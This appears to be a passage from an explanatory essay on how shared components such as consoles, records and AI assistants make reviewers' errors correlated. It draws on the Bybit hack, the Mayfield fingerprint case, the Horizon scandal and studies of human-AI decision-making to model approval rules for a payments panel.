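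Bybit's forensic investigators concluded that the attackers altered the interface through a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The altered interface worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction from the targeted offline wallet. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer from that wallet to one used for daily business, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the offline wallet.

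Rivas and colleagues assume that the web page showed every signer the intended transfer. Each signer's key was on a separate hardware device, which received the substituted transaction and prompted the signer to confirm it. Some models of these devices display the destination and the type of operation, while others display something unreadable for the user to sign. Even the more readable display would have been hard to interpret, because the important part was a long string of characters. The type of operation was unusual for Bybit, but the exchange had made a genuine transaction of the same type on 14 January.

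Several checks could have revealed the substitution. Trail of Bits recommends that signers compute a transaction's identifying code on a separate computer and compare it in full with the code on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that tests transactions against the company's own policies. Bybit had an automated risk engine for suspicious withdrawals, but according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, it probably was not meant to monitor the developer's computer or the interface.

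The shared interface explains why all the signers saw the same false information at the same moment, and why more signers using it would have added little. It doesn't fully explain why nobody caught the difference on a hardware device. Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware. Habit and training are partly responsible, but so is the equipment. Signers can't check details that their devices don't show in readable form, and Rivas and colleagues consider such blind signing so likely that designers should plan for it. It is uncertain how much each factor contributed, because outsiders wrote both technical analyses and Trail of Bits cautions that it inferred some of Bybit's practices.

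Bybit's hardware devices could serve as a second evidence source only if they showed the right information in a form that signers would understand and bother to read. Someone listing the components before the theft could easily have counted the devices without checking this, because they were separate from the web page and held the right information.

### Brandon Mayfield and the fingerprint search

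At Bybit the shared component was corrupt. In the Mayfield case it worked as its designers intended.

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints from the evidence. On 19 March the FBI Laboratory identified a print from a plastic bag as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and Mayfield went free the next day. The fullest account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Justice.

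Four experienced examiners made or endorsed the match. The report's chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, gives the basis for each verdict. Terry Green of the FBI began with a computer search of a fingerprint database covering tens of millions of people. The search returned twenty candidates, of whom Mayfield ranked fourth, and Green decided that Mayfield's print matched. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the match after waiting for Mayfield's original inked prints. Wieners, the head of the unit, reviewed their results and agreed. Kenneth Moses, whom the court appointed to review the match independently, also agreed. Massey, Wieners and Moses all started from the candidate the search had produced and knew what the FBI had concluded.

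A search of this kind finds the true source of a print if the database contains it, but it also finds the most similar prints from other people, and these are likely to be more similar in a larger database. Up to ten features of the print from the bag matched both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's in position and spacing, which the Inspector General called extremely unusual. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ is the share of examiners who would get a comparison wrong. The search had produced a comparison with a very high θ, and adding examiners helps least in such cases.

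Ken Smith, an examiner, served for 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, all but one involving candidates from computer searches. His recollection supports the Inspector General's warning about close look-alikes, but it doesn't give an error rate, because he didn't say how many correct identifications also began with a search.

The mistake was easy to make because the two men's prints were similar, but the examiners' method allowed it. Green marked five features that had no counterpart in Daoud's print, and the Inspector General concluded that he had read them into the blurred print from the bag after seeing them in Mayfield's. The examiners also explained away differences, including the whole upper left part of the print. If Green had written down what he could see in the print from the bag before looking closely at any candidate, the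 invented features would probably have stood out.

The evidence about pressure is weaker. Green had searched at least seven other prints from the same investigation without declaring a match, and the pressure to identify those was just as great. The laboratory didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim when it made the identification, but it knew by mid-April, and the Inspector General thought his religion and his legal work for a convicted terrorist had probably contributed to its failure to reconsider. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI examiners, who hadn't asked why, repeated that they were "absolutely confident".

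Investigators disagreed about whether knowing the first verdict had swayed the later ones. An international panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI thought it had "tainted" them. The Inspector General found too little evidence that it had swayed Massey, partly because Moses, who was under no pressure to please FBI colleagues, had reached the same conclusion. Moses's agreement is better evidence against pressure from colleagues than against the influence of the first verdict. He later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he too knew that others had already made the match. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him. He also said that in about three years as head of the unit, he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had completed thousands of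 identifications. The lack of disputes means either that the first examiners were very careful or that the verifiers were catching very few mistakes.

For a time the FBI blamed another shared component, the digital image of the print. The Inspector General rejected this explanation because the image was sharp enough for consultants to identify Daoud from it. A component that all the reviewers used may therefore not have caused their error, and a good next step after finding one is to give it to people who lack the suspected bias.

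### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the postmaster running it had to make up the difference. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never happened, and that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered this before the system went live. Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Many hundreds of people across the UK were wrongly convicted, and thousands were held responsible for losses that weren't real.

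A postmaster who saw a shortfall on the screen could not dispute it there. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes a helpline that postmasters had to call instead, and says that the Post Office treated the shortfalls they challenged as undisputed debts. An auditor would then find less cash in the branch than Horizon showed there should be. Counting the banknotes independently confirmed only how much cash was in the branch, because the figure for how much should have been there still came from Horizon.

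Prosecutors and courts received the resulting figure with an explicit or implied assurance that the system was reliable. In Scotland and Northern Ireland the prosecuting authorities were independent of the Post Office, but this did not correct the figure, because they too relied on Horizon data in most or all of their cases, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry.

The fault also produced evidence that seemed to confirm Horizon's figures. Some postmasters who couldn't pay an unexplained shortfall falsified their accounts to hide it, so a court could see both a loss and an apparent attempt to conceal it. In 2010 an internal report by Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, defended Horizon and cited the record of prosecutions as evidence that postmasters were guilty and the system was sound. Those prosecutions had relied on Horizon, so they provided little independent evidence of its reliability.

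Fujitsu held better evidence, in the form of a complete record of every keystroke in a branch and logs of known errors, and the Post Office had a contractual right to obtain it. The Court of Appeal knew of no prosecution among the 42 before it in which the Post Office had disclosed the error logs. Years later, it emerged that Fujitsu could change a branch's data without the postmaster's knowledge. Complaints from different branches might also have revealed a pattern, but each postmaster saw only one branch.

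The software produced the false figures, but people at the Post Office decided to treat them as proof, make postmasters explain them, and withhold logs that might have explained them. They also had an incentive to do this. Ismay warned that if an outside review suggested the Post Office doubted its own systems, all its prosecutions would have to stop and past convictions would come into question. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. According to the New Law Journal (2021), the court considered the failures of investigation and disclosure so "egregious" that prosecuting any of the Horizon cases was an affront to conscience.

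Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the system arrived, so an organisation that took them seriously could have found at least some of the faults early. It seems fair to blame the software for the first false shortfalls and the institution for most of the following decade of convictions. A more detailed division of blame has to wait for the remaining five volumes of the inquiry's report. In July 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), by the inquiry's chairman, said they were still some months from completion.

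### When reviewers cannot review

An outage misleads nobody by itself. The damage depends on what the system does while the reviewers are away.

On 12 June 2025, a fault at Google Cloud disrupted Google's own services and those of many customers for several hours. Google's incident report traced the fault to a policy record with blank fields, which spread to data centres around the world within seconds. Service Control, a program that checks whether incoming requests are authorised and within quota, couldn't handle the blanks and crashed in region after region. Google had released the program's new code one region at a time, which should catch such faults, but the defective part didn't run until the record arrived.

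The outage also disabled some of the systems that would have reported it. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the service that publishes them was down too. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and received no warning. An approval panel would have the same problem if its console, its voting service and the alarm that reports their failure all ran on one provider.

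Google said afterwards that it would redesign Service Control to fail open, so that requests could proceed when a check was unavailable. This is sensible where one unchecked request does little harm and blocking all requests does a lot. That reasoning doesn't apply to the payments panel, which exists because a single unchecked payment may do a lot of harm.

Suppose review is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the system fails open and harmful payments are no more common during outages than at other times, 0.1% of them go out without review. For three independent reviewers under a 3-of-3 rule, this doubles the false-approval rate, as a console fault of the same frequency did.

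That comparison makes failing open look worse than it may be, because it leaves out how rare harmful payments are. If the company makes 100,000 payments a year and ten are harmful, failing closed holds up about 100 acceptable payments a year, while failing open lets through an average of one harmful payment every 100 years. If each delay costs £5, failing closed saves money only if a harmful payment costs more than £50,000.

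The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that outages and harmful payments are unrelated. A fraudster who learns that the panel is down will act before it returns. An AI agent may also behave worse during the same outage, for example if it loses access to the supplier records and guesses instead. Either possibility favours failing closed for large payments, even if small ones may proceed.

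Failing closed isn't always the safe choice for other kinds of action. If an agent asks for permission to switch off an overheating pump, blocking the request leaves the pump running. The designer has to decide which state of the pump is safe and make the system reach that state without a vote. Holding requests until review returns may also leave reviewers with a backlog large enough to cause approval fatigue. If a manager can release urgent payments during an outage, those payments fall under a 1-of-1 rule, whatever the panel's usual threshold is.

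### The payments panel, step by step

The company in the running example has three reviewers, Alice, Ben and Carla, and believes it has two evidence sources. Alice and Ben look up suppliers' account numbers in a commercial directory, while Carla uses the company's own supplier file.

Tracing one payment shows that the supplier file Carla checks, which had been counted as a second source of evidence, is a copy of the directory Alice and Ben use. Every night a program overwrites the file with the directory's latest entries.

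The trace also reveals two problems that the reviewers can't catch. Payments under £5,000 skip review, and the selection rule compares amounts without converting currencies, so a larger payment can also skip review if it's in a currency worth more than the pound. After review, the payment program looks up the account number again instead of using the one the reviewers approved. It sometimes runs a day later, and the nightly update may have changed the number by then.

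The company can then roughly estimate the effect of the faults that mislead reviewers. If the directory, the log pipeline, the console and the checklist each mislead all three reviewers on 0.5% of harmful payments, and their faults occur independently, c is 1 − 0.995⁴, or just under 2%. Each rate is small, but together the four produce the twentyfold rise in false approvals that the earlier calculation attributed to a single bad console. The selection and execution faults add to this, since they release payments that the panel never saw or would have rejected.

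One payment shows only one route through the system, so the company should repeat the exercise for a refund, an urgent payment and anything else that takes a different route. The table below shows the completed exercise for an ordinary supplier payment.

| Step and component | Who relies on it | Fault to look for | Misleads or stops reviewers? | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record: commercial directory, copied nightly to the supplier file | All three | Wrong data: an old account number | Misleads all three | The supplier, when its money fails to arrive |
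| Log pipeline: carries invoices and the agent's log to the console | All three | Missing data: a fraud warning never arrives | Misleads all three | Nobody, unless someone compares entries at both ends |
| Selection: sends payments of £5,000 or more to review | All three | Missing data: a large foreign payment counts as small | Neither: they never see the payment | An accountant who compares the bank statement with the review queue |
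| Display: web console | All three | Wrong data: the screen shows another supplier's details | Misleads all three | A reviewer who opens the original invoice |
| Written guidance: one checklist | All three | Wrong data: an outdated rule accepts account changes by email | Misleads all three | Someone who knows the current policy and reads the checklist |
| Login and approval service | All three | Outage | Stops all three; payments wait | The reviewers, within minutes |
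| Execution: payment program looks up the account number again | The whole panel | Display differs from what the program executes | Neither: it overrides a correct verdict | An accountant who compares the bank's confirmation with the approved payment |
| Hosting: one cloud account with automatic updates | All three, and the alarm | Outage or faulty update | An outage stops all three; a bad update may mislead them | Perhaps nobody at first, because the alarm runs there too |

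## When reviewers use the same AI assistant

Suppose the company adds an AI assistant to its console. For each payment, the assistant processes the invoice, the contract and the supplier's emails, then displays a short summary and a recommendation to approve or block, with reasons. Alice, Ben and Carla still vote separately, but they now share the assistant, which can make their verdicts more alike in several ways.

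The shared assistant selects what all three reviewers see. If its summary omits an email that asked for a new account number, none of them will consider the email unless they open the correspondence themselves. The assistant also gives them a first answer. A reviewer who starts from "approve" tends to look for a reason to disagree, which is easier to do badly than deciding from scratch. Finally, it gives reasons for that answer. If it explains that the supplier changed banks in March, all three may ask whether that is plausible without asking whether the letter announcing the change was genuine.

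A remedy for one of these effects may leave the others in place. For example, hiding the recommendation until everyone has voted does not keep reviewers from missing an email that the summary left out.

### Better reviewers and a worse panel

An assistant can make every reviewer more accurate and the panel less safe. Suppose that without it, each reviewer independently misses 10% of harmful payments. The assistant recommends blocking 95% of harmful payments and clears the other 5%, meaning that it recommends approving them. When it recommends blocking a harmful payment, each reviewer still approves it 2% of the time. When it clears one, each reviewer approves it 90% of the time. Then

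one reviewer's miss rate = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.064

joint miss rate of three = 0.95 × 0.02³ + 0.05 × 0.9³ = 0.0365

Each reviewer now misses 6.4% of harmful payments instead of 10%, so a company with a single reviewer would be safer. But a 3-of-3 panel allows 3.65% of them instead of 0.1%, and a 2-of-3 panel allows 5.0% instead of 2.8%, because the remaining mistakes fall mostly on the payments that the assistant clears.

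With these figures, the assistant would improve the 3-of-3 panel's results only if it cleared fewer than about one in 735 harmful payments. It would improve the 2-of-3 panel's results if it cleared fewer than about one in 36. A company that tracked only its reviewers' individual accuracy would see an improvement in all of these cases.

Two of the assumptions may make the assistant look worse than it is. One is that unaided reviewers err independently, but they may already miss many of the payments that the assistant would clear. The other is that reviewers follow the assistant's wrong recommendations 90% of the time. Experiments provide some evidence on both.

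### Mistakes that people and AI share without contact

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the alternative, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer separately. If the answers agree, that answer stands, and if they differ, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The comparison used 10 existing datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

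Separate judgment with a tiebreaker was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people with AI advice, and it did better in every dataset. When the AI was wrong, however, the tiebreaker method was right about 12 points less often than people with AI advice.

Both results come from the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total. People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer 34% of the time, while an unaided tiebreaker reached the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker chose correctly 47% of the time. The AIs were right in 77% of all cases, so the tree gained more from confirming their correct answers than it lost from confirming their mistakes.

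The 47% figure should worry anyone designing a review panel. The AI could not have influenced the tiebreakers, yet they gave the same wrong answer as the AI more than half the time. They did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong, even though those cases should have been easier for people. Each tiebreak followed a disagreement between the AI and a person. When the AI was wrong, the person had been right, so the case was presumably manageable for people, whereas when the AI was right, the person had been wrong, which suggests a harder case.

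This is probably because cases vary in difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee described, and people and AIs find many of the same ones hard. A good deepfake can fool both a person and a detection program even if neither has influenced the other. Taking the assistant away from a reviewer therefore removes its influence, but the reviewer may still miss many of the bad payments the assistant would have cleared.

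Organisations will weigh the overall gain against the loss on the AI's mistakes differently. An average over all cases counts a false alarm and a missed cancer equally, but a payments panel exists mainly to prevent misses. The tree had a higher true-positive rate than advice in all ten datasets, which should mean fewer missed lesions in the medical ones. But it also settles a case when one person's answer matches the AI's, which would be a weak rule for large payments.

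Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by pairing answers that people had already given, so nobody served as a live tiebreaker who knew a case was disputed. Some of the AIs were also simple or old by current standards. A linear text classifier judged the hotel reviews, and ChatGPT 3.5 checked the news headlines.

Adding reasons to the advice didn't reliably solve the problem. In 16 conditions across four of the datasets, the AI's answer came with an explanation or highlighted evidence. The tree was still more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers. The explanations had no consistent effect on how well people could tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

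Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that people were picking up AI errors in a more natural setting. The study used 179 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. All the questions were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and Spiro checked whether the community's forecasts had moved towards those of three AI models. They had, but the models' forecasts also tended to point towards what eventually happened, and people learn more as an event approaches, so the community's forecasts could have moved that way without AI influence. After Spiro allowed for movement towards the truth, the community had moved only about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, which was statistically indistinguishable from no movement.

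This is weak evidence that errors don't pass from AI to people. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that it would need about 500 questions to do so reliably. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and as a group were far more accurate than any of the models. Spiro generated the AI forecasts in 2025, using models that forecasters could not have consulted in early 2023.

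Another of Spiro's results fits the tiebreaker evidence. Before ChatGPT, the forecasters' average biases across five subjects closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from what people had written. Five subjects are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions, possibly by chance. If Spiro is right, though, an assistant will sometimes repeat a mistake the reviewer was already inclined to make, and the reviewer will take the agreement as confirmation.

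### When an assistant makes errors less alike

Shared advice doesn't always make people's mistakes more similar. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital learned to diagnose lung cancer. In the first, 336 of them attended a workshop on ten cases and then classified 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI assistance during the workshop, the diagnosis, both or neither. The AI marked the suspicious area, listed its measurements and gave a probability of cancer. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

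For each mistake a novice made, He and colleagues counted how many of the other 83 people in the same group had misclassified the same scan. This count falls when a group makes fewer mistakes, so the table also gives the approximate count expected if each group's mistakes were spread evenly over the scans (83 times the group's error rate). The last two columns show the accuracy of three-person majorities, first calculated from the actual diagnoses and then assuming the three members' errors were independent.

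| AI assistance | Individual accuracy | Others sharing each mistake | Expected if scattered evenly | Majority accuracy | Majority accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47 | 27 | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 41 | 24 | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 26 | 20 | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 21 | 16 | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, novices made the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict, because many of them found the same scans hard. AI in the workshop made individuals more accurate but barely changed this tendency to make the same mistakes. The committees also became more accurate, but they gained less from the training than they would have if errors had been independent. The gap in accuracy between the actual majority and an independent one widened from 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points.

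AI during the diagnosis reduced the clustering considerably because of how the novices used its advice. Those who had AI only during the diagnosis disagreed with its answer 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. Their mistakes were therefore spread fairly evenly, at about 33% of decisions where the AI was wrong and 23% where it was right. If they had copied every answer, all their mistakes would have been on the five scans the AI got wrong.

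The payments panel is similarly sensitive to how often reviewers follow wrong advice. If Alice, Ben and Carla followed the assistant's wrong clearances one time in three instead of nine times in ten, a 3-of-3 panel would allow about 0.19% of harmful payments, compared with 3.65%.

In the hospital results, however, the share of cancers that novices missed rose from about 21% to 29% in the group with AI only during the diagnosis. Overall accuracy improved because false alarms fell by more. An organisation worried about harmful actions should measure misses separately, since an assistant can raise both accuracy and the miss rate.

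The novices also had conditions that many reviewers lack. They could see the whole scan beside the AI's answer, the hospital offered prizes for accuracy, and there were only 30 cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that chooses which records a reviewer sees, or about a reviewer checking the four-hundredth payment of the day. It tested novices and one AI system, and no one conferred, because He and colleagues simulated the committees from individual diagnoses.

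People may also keep some diversity if they choose their own aids. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, asked 947 people to predict a US inflation figure just before it was published as 6.8%. The aids were a Federal Reserve summary, a statistical projection and a chart of price components. People who received one aid at random predicted 8.66% on average, while people who chose one predicted 7.97%. In a second experiment, 1,198 people estimated how many candies were in a bowl that held 488. Choice again brought the group closer, with an average estimate of 527 among people who chose an aid and 430 among those assigned one at random.

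A simple identity separates accuracy from similarity in such groups:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − spread of their answers

The spread is the variance of the answers. For inflation, individual error minus spread was 34.9 − 31.5, or about 3.5, under random assignment and 22.5 − 21.2, or about 1.4, under choice. Choosing an aid reduced the spread of people's answers, but it reduced individual error by more.

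Similar answers did no harm when the shared aid was good. People who had to use the Federal Reserve summary gave very similar answers and averaged 6.61%, which was better than every mixture of aids. But this was hard to know beforehand, and only 18% of those who chose one aid picked the summary. None of the aids was an AI assistant. The experiments also averaged numbers, so one person's overestimate could offset another's underestimate, which can't happen when three reviewers approve the same harmful payment.

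### Assistants from different vendors

The company might instead give each reviewer an assistant from a different vendor. This helps only as far as the assistants make different mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that they often make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

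Models from the same company agreed in their mistakes more than models from different companies, but on the first question set, sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy adding over 5 points. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes even when they had different makers and designs. A company that buys the best assistant from each of three vendors may therefore be choosing the ones whose mistakes overlap most. Models sold under different brands can also be more closely connected than they appear. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

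The assistant's mistakes can also overlap with those of the AI agent whose payments it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for some models from the grader's own company. If one vendor's model both proposes payments and helps reviewers check them, the assistant may approve exactly the mistakes the agent tends to make.

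Spiro's forecasting data support the same conclusion. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula for effective sample size, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 Spiro reports. Part of the correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, 0 or 1, which is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from entirely separate sources. The 0.77 therefore probably overstates how far the models share mistaken beliefs.

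Confidence also doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from correct answers. In an exploratory comparison on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence. The sample was very small, and not all the comparisons were statistically significant.

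Knowing which vendors supply the models is a poor guide to how different they are, but a company may be able to measure this more directly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. They compressed pairs of answers together, as a computer compresses a file. Two texts with shared patterns take up less space together than two unrelated texts, so the space saved indicates how alike the models are. They corrected this measure for the mix of characters in each text, then compared it with the models' mistakes on ten separate sets of test questions.

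The study's measure of shared failure is zero when two models give the same wrong answers only as often as chance predicts. It averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086, still above chance, for the most different. A common alternative, which compares the meanings of answers, didn't separate the pairs (0.141 and 0.139). Choosing assistants by measured difference might therefore remove about half of the shared failure beyond chance, though the study shows only an association.

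The payments panel needs to know what share of harmful payments both assistants would clear, which none of these studies quite measured. Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong and still choose different answers, but when the only options are approve and block, two assistants that are both wrong about a harmful payment have both cleared it. The company should therefore measure this share using its own records and the instructions it would give the assistants in practice, and it can use seeded cases to get an estimate.

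### What each remedy costs

The table compares the remedies using the payments example. It assumes a 3-of-3 rule, the same assistant as before, and unaided reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful payments. In the middle column, their misses are independent of the assistant's. In the last column, each unaided reviewer independently misses half of the harmful payments that the assistant clears, and few enough of the others to keep their overall miss rate at 10%.

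| Who uses the assistant | Harmful payments allowed, unrelated misses | Harmful payments allowed, overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.10% | 0.67% |
| One reviewer | 0.06% | 1.14% |
| Two reviewers | 0.41% | 2.03% |
| All three | 3.65% | 3.65% |
| All three, after recording a verdict; advice can only add blocks | 0.03% | 0.64% |

**Giving the assistant to only some reviewers** works well if unaided people catch what it misses. One assisted reviewer makes the panel safer than none if the assistant's misses are unrelated to those of unaided reviewers, but less safe if they overlap, because Alice then goes from missing half of the payments that the assistant clears to missing nine-tenths of them. Results from Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers suggest that some overlap is likely, although they concern different tasks.

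Unaided reviewers also lose any help the assistant gives with ordinary mistakes, and they probably take longer. Having reviewers take turns using the assistant might reduce that loss. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, novices who had AI for the first 15 scans classified 87.7% of the next 15 correctly without it, compared with 77.8% for novices who never had it. The group that had used AI also shared fewer mistakes. But this benefit appeared within one set of scans, and it's unclear whether it would last for months.

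Having reviewers record a verdict before they see AI advice protects the panel only if that first verdict counts. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people recorded a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final choice. One task was to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000. When all three advisers were wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time. When the majority was wrong but one adviser dissented, they kept it 60% of the time. Predictions about reoffending and speed dating followed the same pattern. The advisers were simple decision trees with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial assistants.

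The company can prevent such reversals by letting advice turn an approval into a block but never a block into an approval. If reviewers reach their first verdicts as carefully as they would without an assistant, a 3-of-3 panel then can't allow more harmful payments than it would unaided. The last row of the table shows the result if a reviewer who has wrongly approved a payment accepts correct advice to block it 34% of the time, the rate Berger and colleagues observed. The improvement is large when misses are unrelated but tiny when they overlap, because the assistant can't correct reviewers on a payment that it also gets wrong.

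This rule makes reviewers look at each payment twice and causes some false blocks. If the assistant wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable payments, and each reviewer accepts such an objection 20% of the time, about 2.4% of acceptable payments are blocked because of bad advice. That is 2,400 out of 100,000 a year, which the company would have to release by some other process. The rule can also fail unnoticed if reviewers rush their first verdict because they expect the assistant to catch anything serious. The first screen must show the original records, because a summary written by the assistant is already advice.

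Using different assistants lets every reviewer keep some help, but the company must buy, secure and maintain several products and test how far their mistakes overlap. If two assistants each clear 5% of harmful payments, both will clear the same 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but 2.5% if half of one's mistakes are also the other's. The company may also have to accept a less accurate assistant to get one whose mistakes overlap less.

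Each reviewer should see advice from only one of the assistants before voting, or the verdicts will again depend on the same advice. Showing every reviewer advice from several assistants is a different remedy, and the evidence for it is modest. In two of the three tasks in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, three advisers led to better decisions than one did, by about 3 or 4 percentage points. Five advisers did no better than three. Using different assistants also doesn't fix a fault in records that they all use, such as the nightly copy of the commercial directory.

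## Choosing an approval rule for reviewers who share components

No matter how much the company spends on separating its reviewers, they will still share some components, so it needs an approval rule that accounts for what they share. Shared faults change how many false approvals a stricter rule prevents and how many false blocks it adds.

### What the company stands to lose

The standard treatment of this trade-off comes from economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled a committee that accepts projects under a k-of-n rule. The members want the same thing, but each sometimes rejects a good project or approves a bad one, independently of the others. For a committee of fixed size, the best k depends on the members' error rates and on one ratio:

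κ = (share of harmful cases × cost of a false approval) / (share of acceptable cases × cost of a false block)

With the earlier figures of ten harmful payments in every 100,000 and £5 for each payment wrongly held up, κ is the cost of a harmful payment divided by £50,000.

The company should approve a payment if the reviewers' votes are strong enough evidence that it is acceptable. Suppose each reviewer approves 95% of acceptable payments and 10% of harmful ones. An approval is then 9.5 times as likely for an acceptable payment as for a harmful one, and a refusal is 18 times as likely for a harmful payment. Two approvals and a refusal are therefore about 5 times as likely for an acceptable payment (9.5²/18). The ratio is 857 for three approvals and 0.029 for one approval and two refusals. The best threshold is the lowest number of approvals whose ratio is at least κ.

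With three independent reviewers, the company should therefore use a 2-of-3 rule if a harmful payment would cost it between about £1,500 and £250,000, and a 3-of-3 rule if it would cost between £250,000 and about £43 million. Above that, even three approvals are too weak, and this panel shouldn't be able to release the payment. Since the loss from a harmful payment is often roughly its amount, a company could require more approvals for larger payments, though it should check whether fraud is also more common among them.

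Majority rule is best when κ is 1 and reviewers make both kinds of error equally often. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the best threshold is at least a majority if κ is above 1 and reviewers miss harmful cases more often than they refuse acceptable ones. They also found that the best threshold rises with committee size, but by less than one for each member added. A company that goes from three reviewers to five and keeps requiring unanimity has probably made its rule too strict.

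Their model also covers reviewers who work in sequence, where each sees only the payments that earlier reviewers approved. This gives the same result as a unanimity rule, with fewer reviews. But nearly all payments are acceptable, so three reviewers in sequence would do only slightly fewer reviews, an average of about 2.85 per payment instead of 3. Each later reviewer would also know that somebody had already approved the payment.

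Sah and Stiglitz assumed that changing the rule doesn't much change how often each member errs. That assumption is doubtful for people, because a reviewer who knows that two colleagues must also approve may read less carefully. But with independent reviewers, a 3-of-3 rule still allows fewer harmful payments than a 2-of-3 rule unless the stricter rule raises each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to about 30%.

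### Giving one reviewer a veto

A unanimity rule gives every reviewer a veto. A company can instead give a veto to just one of three reviewers by requiring two approvals for each payment, including hers. The choice of that reviewer then matters a good deal.

Suppose Carla stops using the web console and checks each payment by calling the supplier. Alice and Ben still use the console, which misleads them both on 2% of harmful payments. Each reviewer still misses 10% of harmful payments overall and refuses 5% of acceptable ones, and their other errors are independent.

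| Approval rule | Harmful payments allowed | Acceptable payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 3 | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| 2 of 3, including Alice | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| 2 of 3, including Carla | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.3% | 14.3% |

A veto for Alice causes as many false blocks as a veto for Carla but prevents far fewer false approvals, because Alice approves whenever the console misleads her and Ben. At £5 for each false block, Carla's veto is the cheapest of the four rules if a harmful payment costs between about £95,000 and £307,000. Her veto also makes the company dependent on her, so she needs a deputy who doesn't use the console either.

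Some systems implement a veto as a right to object within a set time. This is equivalent to requiring unanimous approval as long as every reviewer can respond. But if the shared console crashes, nobody can object, and every payment goes through when the time runs out. A system that requires recorded approvals blocks the payments in the same situation.

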